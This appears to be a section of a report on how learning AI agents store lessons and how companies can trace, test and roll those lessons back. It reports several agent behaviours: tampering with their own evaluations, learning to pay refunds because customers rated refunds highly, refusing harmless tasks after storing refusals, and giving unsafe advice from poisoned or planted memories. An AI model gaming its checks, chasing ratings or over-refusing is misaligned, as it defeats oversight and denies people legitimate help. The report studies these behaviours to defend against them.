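Suppose a manager notices that the database agent has started to include customers' names in its reports. The manager will want to know what changed and how to reverse it. How easy that is depends on where the agent keeps its lessons:

| Task | Text notes | Knowledge graph | LoRA adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read what the agent learned | Open the file | Look up individual relations | Not possible directly; read the training examples instead |
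| Trace a decision | See which notes were in the prompt, then rerun the task without each | See which relations were in the prompt and follow their links to the logs | Rerun the task without the adapter, which won't identify the example responsible |
| Test a change before use | Run the same tasks with the old and new notes | Do the same, including tasks that reach the changed relation indirectly | Run a broad set of tasks, since any answer may change |
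| Undo a change | Restore an earlier version of the note | Restore the relation and rebuild any summaries based on it | Load an earlier adapter, losing all later lessons |

Even with text, tracing takes some work, because a note's presence in the prompt doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. To check, the manager would have to run the task several times with the note and several times without it, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt.

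Combining stores makes this harder. If engineers have trained the contents of a note into an adapter, deleting the note leaves the learned behavior in place. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* identifies two open questions in existing combined systems: which store should take priority when they conflict, and where to reverse a mistaken update.

Restoring an old version doesn't recover refunds that the agent has already paid. The agent will probably also learn the same shortcut again if customers keep giving high ratings for refunds and the system still treats those ratings as success.

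### Is readable memory safer?

Text memory does better in the table, but its readability makes it safer only if somebody reads the notes and can recognise a dangerous one. A reviewer would need 50 hours to check 3,000 notes at one minute each, and by then the agent would have written more.

A dangerous note may also look reasonable. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a mix of correct memory entries and mostly accurate ones that left out something important. An incomplete entry might record that coffee relieved a headache but omit any limit on how much to drink. With these memories, the models gave misleading or unsafe advice in 76.2% of 108 test cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 67.0% of cases with the memories and 27.3% without them.

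Adding safety instructions lowered the average rate of unsafe behaviour from 76.2% to 55.5%. Giving the models a web search and a tool for correcting their memories lowered it to 38.3%. For records of past actions, such as sharing files or sending emails, the correction tool lowered the rate only from 75.6% to 68.5%, perhaps partly because the models had no web search in those tests. When simulated users rewarded risky answers and complained about cautious ones, the models became less safe with each round.

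Xie and colleagues built these memories to mislead, so an ordinary memory store should be less dangerous. But outsiders can also plant false memories in one.

Zhao and colleagues varied how many entries the agent retrieved and found that it behaved less safely with more of them, although each was harmless. A reviewer who reads the entries one at a time could approve them all, because the risk comes from their combined effect. That effect shows up only when someone tests the agent with the entries in its prompt.

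Text memory is probably easier to repair than an adapter, but being able to read it doesn't show that the agent is safe.

### Practical controls

**Source labels.** Labels that separate confirmed facts from guesses can also show whether a note came from a manager's instruction or a customer's rating. The harness could then stop a rating from overriding company policy. In *Self-improving agents*, an article for a company that sells monitoring software, Kargwal argues that bad lessons are much harder to review or reverse without such labels. The argument is sensible, but none of the experiments in this section measured how much labels improve safety.

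**Limited write access.** A company can let the agent propose notes but require a separate program or person to approve them. Rules about refunds and privacy can go in a file that the agent can read but not change. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit its own safety tests. Kargwal describes an experiment in which agents tried to tamper with their evaluation in about half of the runs, and stopped when the researchers locked it. This supports locking the tests, but is only indirect evidence for restricting access to memory.

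**Testing lessons before saving them.** This has better experimental support. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, require each proposed lesson to state when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what result to expect and how to check it. The system then tries the lesson temporarily on three sets of cases:

- 8 cases where it should help
- 16 cases designed to reveal where it goes wrong, including some that only look similar
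- 16 cases that the agent already handles correctly

By default, the system saves a lesson only if it raises the average score on the first set by at least 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale, fails on no more than 5% of the cases in the second set, and lowers the average on the third by no more than 0.01. For the refund agent, the second set could include a customer who only asks about the exchange policy. If a useful lesson fails in a clearly defined group of cases, the system narrows the lesson's conditions and tests it once more.

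In one run, the system saved 104 of 380 proposed lessons. Another 101 were useful enough to pass the first test, on the cases that prompted them, but were rejected. On average, they failed 22.8% of a second set of cases designed to expose problems. Overall, 3.6% of saved lessons turned out to be harmful, compared with 10.6% without the second set, so testing a lesson only on the cases that prompted it is not enough.

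The method requires a lot of computation. Comparing the agent with and without a lesson on 40 cases takes about 80 attempts, and the system may propose three lessons after each task. The method also needs a reliable way to check results. When a language model's judgement replaced the tests, the agent's average score on AppWorld fell from 78.8% to 74.1%.

A company should keep dated copies of the notes, graph and adapter, and record the base model and harness settings used with each. Kargwal recommends stricter checks for changes that are harder to reverse or affect more of the agent's behaviour, so a new adapter would need more evidence than a new note. Shao and colleagues' checklist for deploying learning agents includes rollback, logs of every change and human approval for important actions, but they did not test it.

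Engineers should rerun safety tests after each new adapter and at regular intervals while the agent adds notes. The refund agent changed between two tests only ten rounds apart, so an unusual event, such as a large refund, should also trigger a test. The agent needs its current notes during the test, because the model may still behave perfectly without them.

A safety test needs enough questions to catch rare failures. If an agent behaves unsafely 2% of the time, a ten-question test will miss the problem with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. With 150 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. The order in which the agent gained its experience can also matter. Kargwal cites a study in which ReasoningBank raised an agent's average score on WebArena by 1.5 points when tasks came in the usual order, and lowered it by 4.5 points when researchers shuffled them. That study measured performance,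 but safety could also depend on task order.

### Remembering human corrections

Learning can also make an agent safer. For example, if a privacy officer tells the database agent not to quote reviews that mention a customer's health, the agent can store the correction and follow it in every later session.

Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this by adding records of 50 harmful tasks to an agent's store. When the records showed the agent refusing, it carried out fewer harmful requests later. This worked even when the store also contained records of it complying with such requests. Adding only records of compliance made it less safe.

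However, agents with stored refusals completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because they had learned to refuse too readily. The database agent might likewise refuse to count the reviews that mention allergies, although a total reveals nothing about any one customer.

More specific corrections may reduce this problem. In a preliminary study, Tang and colleagues found that broad lessons did more harm than specific ones to tasks that only looked similar. The privacy officer could write, "Do not quote or identify customers who mention their health, but totals are allowed." Before saving this correction, the company could test it on one request for a quotation and another for a total.
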